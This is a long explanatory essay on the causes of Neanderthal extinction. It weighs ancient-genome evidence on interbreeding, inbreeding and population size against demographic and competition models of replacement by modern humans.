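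In living Africans, but not in people from other continents, the matching stretches tended to fall where the two copies of the Neanderthal genome differ unusually often. This difference shows which way the DNA moved. Neanderthal DNA entering a modern human population leaves the genomes of the remaining Neanderthals unchanged. But when modern human DNA enters a Neanderthal population, a Neanderthal can inherit a modern human piece from one parent and a Neanderthal piece from the other. The two copies then differ at many positions, and the modern human piece also matches living Africans.

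By this reasoning, about 2.5 per cent of the Vindija genome and 3.7 per cent of the Altai genome came from modern humans. Li and colleagues found two separate periods of such gene flow. Fuller-Wright's *Princeton Geneticists are Rewriting the Narrative of Neanderthals and Other Ancient Humans* dates them to 250,000–200,000 and 120,000–100,000 years ago. The children of these encounters must have stayed with the Neanderthals, because living people carry no trace of them.

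The dates match Apidima, Skhul and Qafzeh well, but geneticists have revised such dates before. *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture* describes an earlier estimate of about 100,000 years ago, which better data moved back to at least 130,000 to 145,000 years ago. The genomes also cannot show where the contact took place.

DNA from modern humans had made the Neanderthal population look larger than it was, because geneticists infer effective population size from the differences between a person's two genome copies. In a population with an effective size of *N*, the common ancestor of the two copies lived on average 2*N* generations ago. For Neanderthals, with an effective size of 2,400, this is 4,800 generations, or about 134,000 years at 28 years per generation. The common ancestor of a modern human piece and a Neanderthal piece lived before the two lineages separated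 around 600,000 years ago, so these pieces differ at least four times as much as two Neanderthal pieces typically do.

If 3 per cent of a Neanderthal's genome paired a modern human segment with a Neanderthal one, the average difference between its two copies of the genome would rise by at least 10 per cent. The estimate of population size would rise in proportion, even though the population was no larger. When Li and colleagues allowed for the modern human DNA, their estimate fell by about 20 per cent. Fuller-Wright reports a drop of 29 per cent, from about 3,400 breeding individuals to about 2,400. On either figure, the Neanderthal population that survived these encounters was already small.

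The mitochondrial DNA and Y chromosomes of later Neanderthals suggest even earlier contact. Both are too similar to those of modern humans for lineages that separated about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthals most likely acquired both from early modern humans. Mothers pass on mitochondrial DNA and fathers pass on the Y chromosome, so both modern human women and men must have had Neanderthal descendants.

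This would also explain why the people of Sima de los Huesos had Denisovan-like mitochondrial DNA, a type that later Neanderthals would have lost. In a small population, one maternal line can replace all the others by chance, so there need not have been many newcomers.

*Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture* puts the mitochondrial transfer at perhaps 300,000 years ago, while Stringer and Crété suggest about 250,000. Both dates are older than any modern human fossil known outside Africa. If either is right, at least one early group met Neanderthals but left no bones that researchers have found.

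### The first lineages in Europe

Modern humans had returned to Europe by about 45,000 years ago, and most of the earliest known groups died out too. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* compares six people from Ranis in Germany with a woman from Zlatý kůň, a cave in Czechia about 230 kilometres away. She was a fifth- or sixth-degree relative of two of them, roughly as close as a second cousin. Her skull has no reliable radiocarbon date, probably because it is contaminated with animal glue, like the Spy shoulder blade. Her family connection gives an approximate date instead, because she probably lived within three generations of a Ranis man who died about 45,000 years ago.

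The relationship suggests that this population was very small. Estimates put its effective size at about 160 over the previous 15 generations and about 300 over the previous 50. In the two best genomes, 5 and 7 per cent of the DNA lay in long stretches where both copies were the same, compared with 7 per cent in the Vindija Neanderthal. These stretches resulted from the small population, not from close relatives having children together. The Ranis man had identical copies of three of five immune-system genes, which may have weakened his defences against infection. But these people had about four times the genetic diversity of Neanderthals overall, so their numbers had probably collapsed only recently, when their ancestors moved into Europe.

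Tests found no ancestry from this population in later hunter-gatherers. Another team had reported a trace of it in two people from Crimea who lived about 36,000 to 37,000 years ago, but the signal did not appear when the test was repeated with the better genomes. An earlier study, *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old*, had already found that the woman's people contributed no ancestry to later Europeans or Asians. The same is true of the man from Peștera cu Oase in Romania, who had a recent Neanderthal ancestor, and of a man who lived at Ust'-Ishim in Siberia about 44,000 years ago.

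The people of Bacho Kiro in Bulgaria are a partial exception. *Initial Upper Palaeolithic humans in Europe had recent Neanderthal ancestry* reports three genomes between 45,930 and 42,580 years old. These people were genetically closer to ancient and living populations of East Asia and the Americas than to later people of western Eurasia. Relatives of the Bacho Kiro group therefore left descendants, mostly outside Europe.

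The evidence comes from only a few sites, and a very small genetic contribution to later populations could go undetected. Even so, several of the first modern human groups in Europe disappeared at about the same time as the Neanderthals, or before them.

Everyone outside Africa whose genome has been sequenced, including the Ranis people, carries DNA from the same episode of interbreeding with Neanderthals. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* dates it to 49,000 to 45,000 years ago and concludes that modern humans who lived outside Africa before about 50,000 years ago belonged to other populations. That would include the Mandrin child. But this conclusion depends on the date, and some earlier estimates for the interbreeding extend back more than 55,000 years.

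### Why a later arrival lasted

Climate helps to explain when people could leave Africa. *The shaping of human diversity* describes a largely warm period from 128,000 to 72,000 years ago that began with heavy tropical rain and greener deserts, when modern humans spread across Africa and into the Levant. If the deserts then dried out, the people of Skhul and Qafzeh would have lost contact with Africa. But mild weather does not explain the later success, because chemical evidence shows that some of the modern humans who reached Europe after 50,000 years ago lived through extreme cold.

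Many researchers instead attribute the later success of modern humans to new culture, such as better tools or wider social networks. But the Skhul beads show that a population that did not last already had at least one supposedly modern habit. Some of the earliest modern humans in Europe also had new tools. The Ranis people made long blade points and the Bacho Kiro people had an early form of the Upper Palaeolithic toolkit, yet neither group left many descendants in Europe. The first appearance of new culture did not decide the outcome, though culture may still have mattered if it took several thousand years to reach a useful level.

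Chance could explain this pattern without any change in ability. Small founding groups often die out, and repeated attempts make an eventual success likely. If each arrival had a one-in-five chance of lasting, four failures in a row would occur about 41 per cent of the time. A run of failures followed by one success is therefore weak evidence that modern humans had improved. The scale of the success is harder to attribute to luck. By 40,000 years ago, people whose Neanderthal ancestry came from the same episode of interbreeding lived from Europe to China, and one of them, found at Tianyuan, near Beijing, belonged to the population ancestral to living East Asians.

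A larger source population would explain both the failures and the final success, because new groups could keep replacing those that died out. Amadei and colleagues assume that modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals by ten or a hundred to one. But estimates of modern human numbers in Eurasia range from a few thousand breeding individuals to millions of people. An advantage in numbers 50,000 years ago also explains why modern humans then succeeded only if that advantage was smaller 120,000 years ago. I find this the most plausible of the four explanations, though there is little evidence that the source population grew.

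The balance could also have shifted because Neanderthals declined in number. Li and colleagues consider their results consistent with a Neanderthal population that was shrinking over time. If it was, later newcomers would have faced fewer Neanderthals than the people of Skhul did, even if the newcomers were no more numerous or capable.

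## Small populations, inbreeding and extinction by chance

If Neanderthal numbers were already falling when modern humans returned to Europe, the Neanderthals might have disappeared anyway. Conservation biologists know several ways a population can die out simply because it is small. Simulations show how much each could have harmed the Neanderthals, and ancient genomes show how small and isolated their groups were.

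### How small populations fail

Most people carry a few faulty gene variants that do no harm as long as the other copy of the gene works. Living people carry the equivalent of 0.58 to 3.2 variants that would kill anyone who inherited two copies, depending on the estimate. If two relatives have a child, the child can inherit the same faulty copy from both. In a small population most potential partners are relatives, so more children die or are born in poor health.

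Small populations also lose genetic diversity. Children inherit a random sample of their parents' variants, and in every generation some variants disappear because nobody happened to pass them on. If *H* is the average difference between a person's two genome copies, and Nₑ is the effective population size, then after *t* generations

Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/(2Nₑ))ᵗ

Genetic diversity falls by a fraction 1/(2Nₑ) each generation, where Nₑ is the effective population size. For Neanderthals, the revised estimate of Nₑ is 2,400, which gives a loss of about 0.02 per cent. In an isolated group with an effective size of 50, the loss is 1 per cent.

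| Effective size | Diversity lost in 100 generations (2,800 years) | Diversity lost in 500 generations (14,000 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2% | 10% |
| 500 | 10% | 39% |
| 50 | 63% | 99% |

The formula assumes that no new variants arrive, but mutation slowly replaces the variants lost by chance, and a population of constant size eventually settles at a stable level of diversity. At a commonly used rate of 1.25 mutations per 100 million positions per generation, an effective size of 2,400 would give about 12 differences per 100,000 positions. The Goyet Neanderthal has about 15. Her low diversity is therefore what we would expect in a population that had been small for a long time, and does not show that the population was shrinking.

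Newcomers restore diversity much faster than mutation does. In the standard model of a population divided into many groups, one newcomer per generation who has children is enough to keep a group's diversity at about 80 per cent of the whole population's.

Natural selection is also weaker in a small population, because chance has more influence on which variants spread. If harmful variants become common, fewer children survive, the population shrinks and chance matters even more. *Q&A: Where did the Neanderthals go?* (2017) raises the possibility that such a "mutational meltdown" contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

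Small populations face two other dangers that are not genetic. When people are few and far apart, some fail to find a partner, and fewer adults can hunt together or look after children. Ecologists call a fall in population growth at low density an Allee effect. Chance can also harm a small group. If only four children in a band grow up in a decade, the probability that all are the same sex is one in eight.

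### Simulating Neanderthals without rivals

In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, Vaesen and colleagues tested whether these dangers alone could have driven the Neanderthals extinct. They ran simulations in VORTEX, a program that conservation biologists use to estimate the survival prospects of endangered species. It follows every individual year by year and draws births, deaths and the sex of each child at random. They left out modern humans and based the Neanderthals' birth and death rates on those of living hunter-gatherers, so the Neanderthals' small numbers were their only disadvantage.

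The simulated populations started with 50, 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000 people. For each size, the team made inbreeding more harmful, or partners harder to find, until at least one of ten runs ended in extinction within 10,000 years. They then increased the harm or the difficulty further until all ten did.

Inbreeding at the levels estimated for living people threatened only the simulated populations that started with 50 people. The lowest published head count for Neanderthals is 5,000. Even if they had lived in a hundred isolated bands of 50, all of those bands would have had to die out, and a population of 50 died out in roughly one run in ten. When the team also modelled the difficulty of finding partners, inbreeding made a difference only in the smallest populations.

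Trouble finding partners was far more dangerous. The simulation used the formula

E = p₀ × N/(N + A)

where *E* is the share of women who give birth in a year, *N* is the population and p₀ is the share when partners are easy to find. The team set p₀ at one third, which means a birth every three years. *A* sets the strength of the effect, and equals the population size at which women give birth half as often as they otherwise would. For populations starting at 1,000, all ten runs ended in extinction once *A* reached 301, which lengthens the interval between births to about four years. At *A* = 200, an interval of 3.6 years, extinction was a matter of luck. Intervals among living hunter-gatherers range from 2.3 to 5.4 years, so the team concluded that quite ordinary birth rates could have been enough to wipe out the Neanderthals.

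This result depends heavily on the simulated population's low growth rate. When partners were easy to find, the population grew by about 0.8 per cent a year, or a quarter per generation. If births fall by one fifth, which lengthens the interval between them to 3.75 years, that growth stops, whatever the size of the population. Hunter-gatherers who have children four years apart and do not die out must have lower death rates than the simulated Neanderthals, so their birth intervals do not show that the simulated decline is realistic.

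The effect would also have to be much stronger to wipe out a large population. For 70,000 people, the highest estimate of the Neanderthal population, the team's simpler model, which leaves out chance, gives a fatal interval of 3.84 years. By the formula, *A* would have to be about 19,600, meaning that women in a population of nearly 20,000 would give birth only half as often as normal. This is hard to believe unless people were scattered extremely thinly. Nobody has measured *A* for Neanderthals, or for most animals. However, the model covers only the search for partners, and a shortage of hunters or childminders would make extinction more likely.

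*Living on the edge* (2019) modelled a population just as finely balanced. If the survival of the youngest children fell by less than 1.5 per cent, the Neanderthals disappeared within 2,000 years, and a fall of 0.4 per cent led to extinction in about 10,000 years. Such a small change would leave no trace in the archaeological record, which makes the idea hard to test. The fall would also have to last for thousands of years, even though a shrinking population usually has more game per person, which tends to raise survival again.

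The timing is also a problem for extinction by chance. Neanderthals survived for about 390,000 years. If their risk of extinction had been one in ten in every 10,000 years, they would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. If the risk had been one in a hundred, their long survival would be unsurprising, but their disappearance just as modern humans spread through Europe would be a remarkable coincidence.

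Vaesen and colleagues argue that a small population will eventually have a run of bad luck, and that modern humans may have brought this on sooner without competing with Neanderthals for anything. By settling between Neanderthal groups, they would have made it harder for those groups to exchange mates. The harm would depend on how isolated the groups already were and how much they needed one another.

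### Close relatives in the Altai

The most extreme known case of inbreeding is a Neanderthal woman who lived at Denisova Cave in the Altai about 120,000 years ago. According to *Ancient genomics* (2015), her genome is compatible with parents who were half-siblings. A child of half-siblings inherits identical copies of 12.5 per cent of the genome on average, but 16.7 per cent of hers lay in identical stretches longer than 2.5 centimorgans, so her parents probably also came from a small population. *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains reveals population structure* (2026) describes a man from the same cave who lived about 10,000 years later. His group was also smaller and more isolated than those of later Neanderthals in Europe.

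DNA from a whole community is better evidence about a society than one couple's choice of partner. *Genetic insights into the social organization of Neanderthals* (Skov, Peyrégne and colleagues, 2022) reports DNA from 11 people from Chagyrskaya Cave, about 100 kilometres from Denisova Cave. They lived between 59,000 and 51,000 years ago and included a father and his adolescent daughter. All eight people with enough DNA for the test had long identical stretches, whereas most Neanderthals in the region should have had few if the Denisova woman's parents had been an exception in a well-mixed population. Stretches longer than 10 centimorgans, which indicate a shared ancestor about ten generations back, made up between 1.6 and 14.9 per cent of their genomes. The total amount of identical DNA resembled that of mountain gorillas, which live in groups of 4 to 20.

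The men's Y chromosomes were much more alike than the group's mitochondrial DNA. On average, two Y chromosomes shared an ancestor about 450 years earlier, compared with about 4,350 years for two mitochondrial sequences. Skov and colleagues simulated several explanations, and the best fit was a community of 20 in which at least 60 per cent of the women had come from other communities. A community of 300 in which a few men fathered most of the children fitted only slightly worse, but other evidence suggests that Neanderthal communities had no more than about 60 members.

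If the best fit is right, these people avoided the worst effects of living in a tiny group because women moved between groups. A closed group of 20 would lose 2.5 per cent of its diversity per generation, and more than 90 per cent in 100 generations, so the community depended on having neighbours. Skov and colleagues caution that the Altai was the eastern edge of the Neanderthal range, where groups may have been unusually isolated. There are also hints of inbreeding further west. *Skeletal Anomalies in The Neandertal Family of El Sidrón (Spain)* (2019) describes 17 inborn anomalies among 13 individuals and attributes them to inbreeding, though bones are less direct evidence of it than DNA.

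### Thorin

The strongest case for isolation in western Europe is a Neanderthal man from Grotte Mandrin, nicknamed Thorin. Slimak, Vimala and colleagues (2024), in *Long genetic and social isolation in Neanderthals before their extinction*, found that the two copies of his genome were identical in stretches at least five million positions long, which together made up about 7 per cent of it. Some stretches were more than 20 million positions long, which suggests recent inbreeding. His lineage had separated from that of the Vindija Neanderthal in Croatia about 103,000 years ago, and the team found no sign that his ancestors had mixed with any other late Neanderthals after that. His closest known relative was a Neanderthal from Gibraltar. The team concluded that his people had been genetically isolated for about 50,000 years, even though other Neanderthals lived in neighbouring regions.

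In *The impressive genetic diversity of the last Neanderthals*, the anthropologist John Hawks rejects the idea that two populations lived a few days' walk apart for 50,000 years without mixing. The date of a split shows when two lineages separated, but not where their descendants lived afterwards. The Vindija Neanderthal was more closely related to the people of Chagyrskaya, nearly 6,000 kilometres away, than to Thorin, who lived about 1,000 kilometres away. Hawks proposes that the ancestors of the Vindija and Chagyrskaya Neanderthals spread over a huge area, perhaps from the east. They could have reached western Europe long after their lineage separated from Thorin's, and the two populations may have been neighbours for only a short time.

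Hawks's account is more plausible, and some of Slimak and colleagues' results support it. A Neanderthal from Les Cottés in France, who lived about 43,000 years ago, carried DNA from a lineage that had separated from the others about 89,000 years ago, so distant lineages sometimes mixed. The tools found with Thorin also do not clearly derive from older traditions of the Rhône valley, which suggests his people came from elsewhere.

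Hawks also doubts that Thorin's people were especially fragile. The amount of identical DNA in Thorin's genome resembles that of people in communities where cousins often marry. Several African hunter-gatherer populations alive today descend from groups that separated more than 50,000 years ago. Mixing can even benefit populations that have long been apart, because each may have working versions of genes that are faulty in the other.

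All of this rests on one man's genome, and the team read each position only 1.3 times on average. It is also uncertain when he lived between 52,000 and 42,000 years ago, though the newest finds at the site favour the later date.

### Two studies of the last Neanderthals

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about the state of the last European Neanderthals. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* describes a population that went through two crises. The first came during a severe cold period, when Neanderthal sites became concentrated in southern France. The researchers compared mitochondrial DNA from 22 late Neanderthals, and 20 belonged to a single maternal lineage that began to branch about 65,000 years ago. Its members lived from Spain to the Caucasus. The researchers infer that most older lineages disappeared and that survivors from southwestern France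 repopulated the continent.

The second crisis came shortly before the Neanderthals died out. The researchers used the mitochondrial family tree to estimate how the effective population size had changed. Lineages in a small population tend to share a recent common ancestor, so many lineages converging within a short period suggest that the population was small at the time. The researchers estimate that the effective population size began to fall sharply about 44,500 years ago and was lowest around 42,000 years ago.

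This curve rests on only 25 sequences from western Eurasia, and the method assumes a single population that mixes freely. If several of the people came from the same local population, their lineages would share recent ancestors, which could make the curve fall even if the population had not shrunk. The researchers reduced this risk by excluding identical sequences from the same site. They also found almost as much mitochondrial diversity at Goyet as among all other late Neanderthals. The fall may be real, but its size and date are uncertain.

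Bossoms Mesa and colleagues studied 27 Neanderthals from Belgium and France and found a healthier population. The Goyet woman, whose genome they sequenced to 22-fold coverage, had no sign of recent inbreeding. None of the Goyet individuals they could test were close relatives, although they were victims of cannibalism and may not have belonged to one community. Neanderthals from different caves in the Meuse Basin differed little genetically, so people or their children must have moved between groups.

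The team also tested whether harmful variants had built up over time, as they do in some endangered species. They compared early and late Neanderthals on the ratio of mutations that change a protein to those that do not, the predicted damage from such changes, and whether mutations fell at positions that rarely vary between species. None of these measures differed significantly. Two came close to significance, and there are few good Neanderthal genomes, so the tests could have missed a modest increase. But diversity did not fall over time either, and the identical stretches did not become longer or more common. These results are good evidence against a slow mutational meltdown.

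Harmful variants could still have been a constant burden. Kelley Harris and Rasmus Nielsen estimated that Neanderthals were at least 40 per cent less fit than modern humans. But if Neanderthals had lived with this burden for hundreds of thousands of years, it cannot by itself explain why they disappeared when they did.

The two studies are compatible, partly because they measured different things. Each person has only one version of mitochondrial DNA, inherited from the mother, so a population holds a quarter as many independent copies of it as of most of the genome. Chance therefore removes mitochondrial lineages about four times as fast. One maternal line can replace the others across a continent while much older variation survives elsewhere in the genome. The Y chromosomes from Fonds-de-Forêt and Trou Magrite in Belgium, for example, most resemble those from Chagyrskaya and belong to a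 branch that separated about 118,000 years ago. The nuclear genomes also fit a spread after 65,000 years ago, since the Belgian population separated from the Vindija population only about 54,000 years ago.

The studies also covered different areas. The Meuse Basin may have been unusually well connected, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues say their results could be a local anomaly. Even in their sample, the Neanderthal from Couvin belonged to the same deep maternal lineage as Thorin. A woman from Arcy-sur-Cure in France seems to have come from a population that separated from the others about 131,000 years ago, though the data are poor and the margin of error is wide.

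A late decline in population would also have been too quick to change the genome much. The period from 44,500 to 42,000 years ago lasted only about 90 generations. Even if the effective population size had dropped to 500 at the start, less than 9 per cent of genetic diversity would have been lost by the end. The Goyet woman probably lived about 45,000 years ago, before the decline began.

Inbreeding would show up much sooner, as long stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome. The Goyet woman's parents were not close relatives, even though she was born near the population's low point if her radiocarbon date of 43,000 to 42,000 years ago is right. That date may be too young.

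The late fall does not show that Neanderthals would have disappeared without modern humans, because modern humans were already living at Ranis in Germany by the time it began. If modern humans cut Neanderthal groups off from one another, as Vaesen and colleagues suggest, Neanderthals born after 44,000 years ago should have more long identical stretches of DNA than earlier people from the same region. Slimak and colleagues found many such stretches in both Thorin and a late Neanderthal from Mezmaiskaya in the Caucasus. But Thorin's lineage had separated from the others long before modern humans reached Mandrin, and neither region has an earlier genome from the same local population for comparison.

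## Greater numbers and competition for the same resources

Modern humans could have reduced Neanderthal numbers simply by living off the same land. If they could raise slightly more children on the same food, or if more of them kept arriving, the Neanderthals could have disappeared over many generations.

### Two populations and one food supply

Ecologists describe this kind of competition with a pair of equations. For an area with N Neanderthals and S modern humans, they are

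dN/dt = rN(1 − (N + aS)/K_N)

dS/dt = rS(1 − (S + aN)/K_S)

The left-hand sides are the yearly changes in each population. The growth rate r is how fast a population grows when it is small and food is plentiful. K_N and K_S are carrying capacities, the numbers of Neanderthals and modern humans that the area could support if either lived there alone. The coefficient a measures how far their needs overlap. When a is 0, the populations do not affect each other, and when a is 1, an extra modern human slows Neanderthal growth as much as an extra Neanderthal would.

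Suppose modern humans have filled the area, so that S = K_S, and only a few Neanderthals remain. The Neanderthals decline if a × K_S is greater than K_N. Now suppose a few modern humans arrive in an area full of Neanderthals. The modern humans increase if K_S is greater than a × K_N. When both conditions hold, modern humans replace the Neanderthals completely, however few modern humans there were at the start.

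If the two populations have identical needs, both conditions reduce to K_S being larger than K_N, and the size of the difference affects only the speed. If K_N = 100, K_S = 110 and r = 0.5 per cent a year, then with modern humans at capacity the Neanderthal population changes by 0.5 per cent × (1 − 110/100) = −0.05 per cent a year. It halves about every 1,400 years, or 50 generations. A band of 25 would lose one member in 80 years, too slowly for anyone living through it to notice, but the decline would continue until the Neanderthals were extinct.

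Modern humans first have to reach capacity, which is also slow because the Neanderthals are already eating most of the food. If modern humans start as 1 per cent of the combined population, they need about 10,000 years to make up half of it and about 19,000 to make up 99 per cent. The table shows the results for larger advantages.

| Advantage of modern humans in carrying capacity | Time for Neanderthals to halve, once modern humans are at capacity | Time for modern humans to go from 1 to 99 per cent |
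|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,400 years | 19,000 years |
| 25% | 550 years | 8,300 years |
| 35% | 400 years | 6,200 years |

The philosophers Currie and Meneganzin (2022), in *Not by demography alone*, put the coexistence of the two populations at 6,000 years or more in Europe, and up to 20,000 if the Levant is included. By this calculation, the European figure would fit an advantage of roughly 35 per cent, and the longer one an advantage of only 10 per cent. These figures are rough. Doubling the growth rate halves all the times, so a smaller advantage would be enough. New arrivals from outside the area also speed up replacement.

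Neanderthals could have survived if their needs were different enough from those of modern humans. If modern humans have a 10 per cent higher carrying capacity, Neanderthals disappear only when the competition coefficient a is above 0.91. At a = 0.8, both persist, and the same area settles at 33 Neanderthals and 83 modern humans. With a 35 per cent advantage, Neanderthals disappear whenever a is above 0.74, so a denser population can exclude a rival whose diet is noticeably different. With the 10 per cent advantage and a above 1.1, for instance because the two populations drive each other off hunting grounds, the outcome depends on which population is already numerous. A few modern humans could not then establish themselves among many Neanderthals, despite their higher carrying capacity.

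### A small difference in death rates

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow made an early calculation of this kind in *The demographic modelling of Neanderthal extinction* (1989). He found that if Neanderthals had a slightly higher death rate than modern humans, a difference of 2 per cent could lead to their extinction in about 30 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Later writers often cite the result because it can explain the extinction without any dramatic cause.

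The effect of a 2 per cent difference depends on how often it applies. If two fewer children in every hundred survived to have children of their own, and the population was otherwise stable, 55 per cent of the Neanderthal population would remain after 30 generations. If two more people in every hundred died each year, fewer than one in ten million would remain over the same period. A 2 per cent difference could therefore produce extinction in a thousand years only if it applied repeatedly during each person's life, which would add up to a large difference in survival.

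Archaeologists also cannot detect a survival gap this small. Suppose half of modern human children reached adulthood and 48 per cent of Neanderthal children did. Researchers would need the remains of about 9,800 people from each population to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that difference with a standard statistical test. They have remains from a few hundred Neanderthals, most of them fragments. Zubrow's result therefore shows how small a difference would have been enough for modern humans to replace Neanderthals, but no excavation can confirm that the difference existed.

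### Whether they needed the same land

The two populations could have competed only if they wanted the same places and food. Banks, d'Errico and colleagues (2008), in *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion*, tried to establish this by combining the locations of dated archaeological sites with detailed simulations of the climate during alternating cold and mild phases. For each population they worked out an "eco-cultural niche", the range of conditions in which people with a given way of life could settle, and then mapped where in Europe those conditions occurred.

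Neanderthals and modern humans had similar niches. During a mild phase that began about 38,000 years ago, the Neanderthals of south-western Europe withdrew southwards, although a model by Banks and colleagues still showed suitable land further north. The researchers concluded that the expansion of modern humans, not climate, had pushed the Neanderthals out.

The argument is logically valid, because people who leave land they could still live on must have some other reason to go. But it depends on Neanderthals surviving into that mild phase, and the evidence that they did has weakened since 2008. If they withdrew earlier, researchers have to compare the withdrawal with the climate of an earlier phase. Banks and colleagues also had to identify most of the inhabitants from their tools. Even in the same climate and valley, two populations can hunt different animals, and in the equations a measures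 the overlap in what they use.

The error could also run the other way, making the groups' needs look more different than they were. Researchers reconstruct a niche from the places where people lived, and people who had already lost the best land to a rival would leave sites only on the remaining land.

Burke, Pomeroy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial resilience and population replacement in Europe during MIS 3*, used models of habitat suitability to test competitive exclusion alongside climate, habitat change and demography. Manners's news report gives their conclusion in its title, *Study Rules Out Climate and Competition as Sole Causes of Neanderthal Extinction*. Competition could still be one cause among several, but this conclusion goes against the claim of Banks and colleagues that competition can account for the outcome.

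### Culture that depends on numbers

The equations treat carrying capacity as fixed, but people with better equipment get more food from the same land. Michael Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki built this into *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (2016). Each population in their model has a level of culture, meaning its stock of skills and knowledge. A higher level of culture allows a larger population, which in turn maintains a higher level of culture.

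*The effect of spatial bottleneck on human eco-cultural range expansion* explains that this feedback can produce two stable states, a small population with few skills and a large population with many. A small population tends to stay small because it has too few people to keep up a complicated set of skills, and it cannot grow without those skills. Two populations with the same mental abilities could therefore differ in density for a very long time because of their histories.

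Gilpin and colleagues modeled when a small group of modern humans could exclude a larger local population of Neanderthals. Exclusion was possible whether the modern humans started with a higher level of culture and equal learning ability or had a better ability to learn. It was more likely when populations grew faster than culture changed, plausibly because a small founding group cannot keep a rich culture indefinitely and has to multiply before its skills fade to the level its numbers can sustain. Exclusion was also more likely when a difference in culture changed the competition itself, so that the more skilled population took more food from the other than it lost.

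This model could explain the failure of early groups such as the people of Ranis, who may have been too few to keep the advantage of new tools, although bad luck could explain it too. The model assumes that the two populations differed in culture or learning ability, so it can show how that difference could decide the outcome but not where it came from. If skills depend on population size, the modern humans' culture could have come from larger populations elsewhere, and population size would again be the explanation.

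### Replacement without any advantage

In Kolodny and Feldman's 2017 model, small bands live across Europe, and neither Neanderthals nor modern humans have an advantage. Bands die out at random, with the same risk for both populations (ZME Science, 2017). Other bands take over the empty territories, and a new band of modern humans occasionally arrives from Africa.

Kolodny called his and Feldman's model of Neanderthal replacement "the simplest model that we can build" without selection or environmental change, according to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on the Extinction of Neanderthals* (2017). They ran it hundreds of thousands of times. One population had to disappear in every run, because the model does not let both share a niche permanently, and in most runs the Neanderthals disappeared within 12,000 years of modern humans' arrival.

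Repeated migration from Africa gives modern humans an advantage even if chance alone decides who takes each vacated territory. If a single modern human band settled one of 500 territories in Europe, its descendants would have only a one-in-500 chance of eventually holding all of them. But suppose that bands from Africa take one in every 50 vacated territories and neighbours take the rest, in proportion to their numbers. The expected Neanderthal share then falls by 2 per cent each time the average territory changes hands. It halves after about 34 changes, or 3,400 years if territories change hands once a century. Neanderthals cannot make up the loss because there is no outside population of Neanderthals to send replacements.

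The model accounts for the earlier encounters, which Neanderthals survived, only by assuming that migration increased some time after 60,000 years ago, and it does not explain the increase. It also allows up to 12,000 years for the replacement, while evidence from Europe points to an overlap of about half that.

*Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* reached the opposite conclusion by modeling how both populations spread across a map with a changing climate. The simulated Neanderthals died out realistically only if modern humans were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt swings in temperature and vegetation mattered in some regions, above all in northern Europe, but were not a major cause of the extinction as a whole between 50,000 and 35,000 years ago. The results differ partly because Kolodny and Feldman's model only needed the Neanderthals to disappear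 within a broad period, by any route. This model used real geography and a narrower period, so it had a harder pattern to match.

Kolodny and Feldman described their neutral model, which assumes no differences between the populations, as an "alternative that should a priori be preferred", meaning preferred before looking at evidence, because it assumes less. Currie and Meneganzin reject this. They point out that people often confuse a model without such differences with a purely demographic explanation. Numbers can decide an outcome even when one side has an advantage, and populations can still compete when neither does. In the neutral model itself, Neanderthals cannot use territory that modern humans hold. Simplicity is a good reason to try a model first, but a poor reason to believe it when several others fit the same few facts.

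### Counting people in south-western France

Most of these explanations would be more convincing if archaeologists could show that modern humans were more numerous. Paul Mellars and Jennifer French claimed to have shown this in *Tenfold Population Increase in Western Europe at the Neandertal-to-Modern Human Transition* (2011). They studied the Aquitaine region of south-western France, which has one of the densest records of sites from the period. They compared the late Mousterian and the Châtelperronian, which they attributed to Neanderthals, with the Aurignacian.

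Mellars and French estimated population indirectly, from the number of occupied sites, the area the sites covered, and the density of stone tools and animal food remains within them. All were higher in the Aurignacian. Multiplied together, the increases came to about tenfold, and they argued that greater numbers alone might have been a critical factor in the replacement.

A tenfold difference in density would have overwhelmed the Neanderthals. In the competition equations, with identical needs and a maximum growth rate (r) of 0.5 per cent a year, Neanderthals living among modern humans at ten times the Neanderthals' original density would halve in number about every 15 years.

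Tamara Dogandžić and Shannon McPherron published a critical comment in 2013, to which Mellars and French replied. Site counts are an imperfect proxy for population size. They have to be divided by the length of time over which people made the sites, and the start and end of each tradition are uncertain. If the Aurignacian in the region lasted twice as long as assumed, the number of sites per century would be half as large. A group that moves camp frequently also leaves more sites than a group of the same size that stays put.

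The density of tools in a layer depends on how many tools each person made and threw away, and on how quickly sediment built up between visits. Slow build-up packs the remains of many visits into a thin layer, which makes it look as if many people were there at once. Animal bones pose a further problem because older ones have had longer to decay.

Multiplying the proxies makes these errors worse. If each of three measures overstated the increase by half, the product would be more than three times too large, and a threefold rise would appear to be tenfold. If each measure were twice too large, an apparent tenfold rise would be a real rise of only 25 percent. Multiplication is also valid only if each measure captures something the others do not. A larger group takes up more floor and leaves more tools, so multiplying area by tools may partly count the same people twice.

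Even if the population did increase, the increase might have come too late to explain the replacement. The Aurignacian lasted for thousands of years, and dense settlement towards its end doesn't show how many modern humans there were when they met Neanderthals. The people of Ranis, for example, belonged to a very small population. If modern humans multiplied after the Neanderthals had gone, perhaps because of their disappearance, the high numbers in south-western France were a result of the replacement.

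### Simulating the whole of Europe

The simulation of Europe that Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in November 2026 is the most detailed model so far, and it does not rely on site counts. The team first reconstructed the food supply in thousand-year steps, as RexMolón's *Extinción de los neandertales* describes. An earlier version of the study, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, lists the inputs, which include plant growth, the mass of plant-eating animals it could feed, and the share of those animals that other predators would take. The team used these to estimate how many people each area could support.

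They then added people to this landscape with an agent-based model, which simulates many individuals or groups, each with its own rules for moving, reproducing and dying. Whether the population survives depends on what happens to all of them. The team varied diet, growth rates and mobility over thousands of runs. Some runs had no modern humans, and others had modern human populations of different sizes and distributions.

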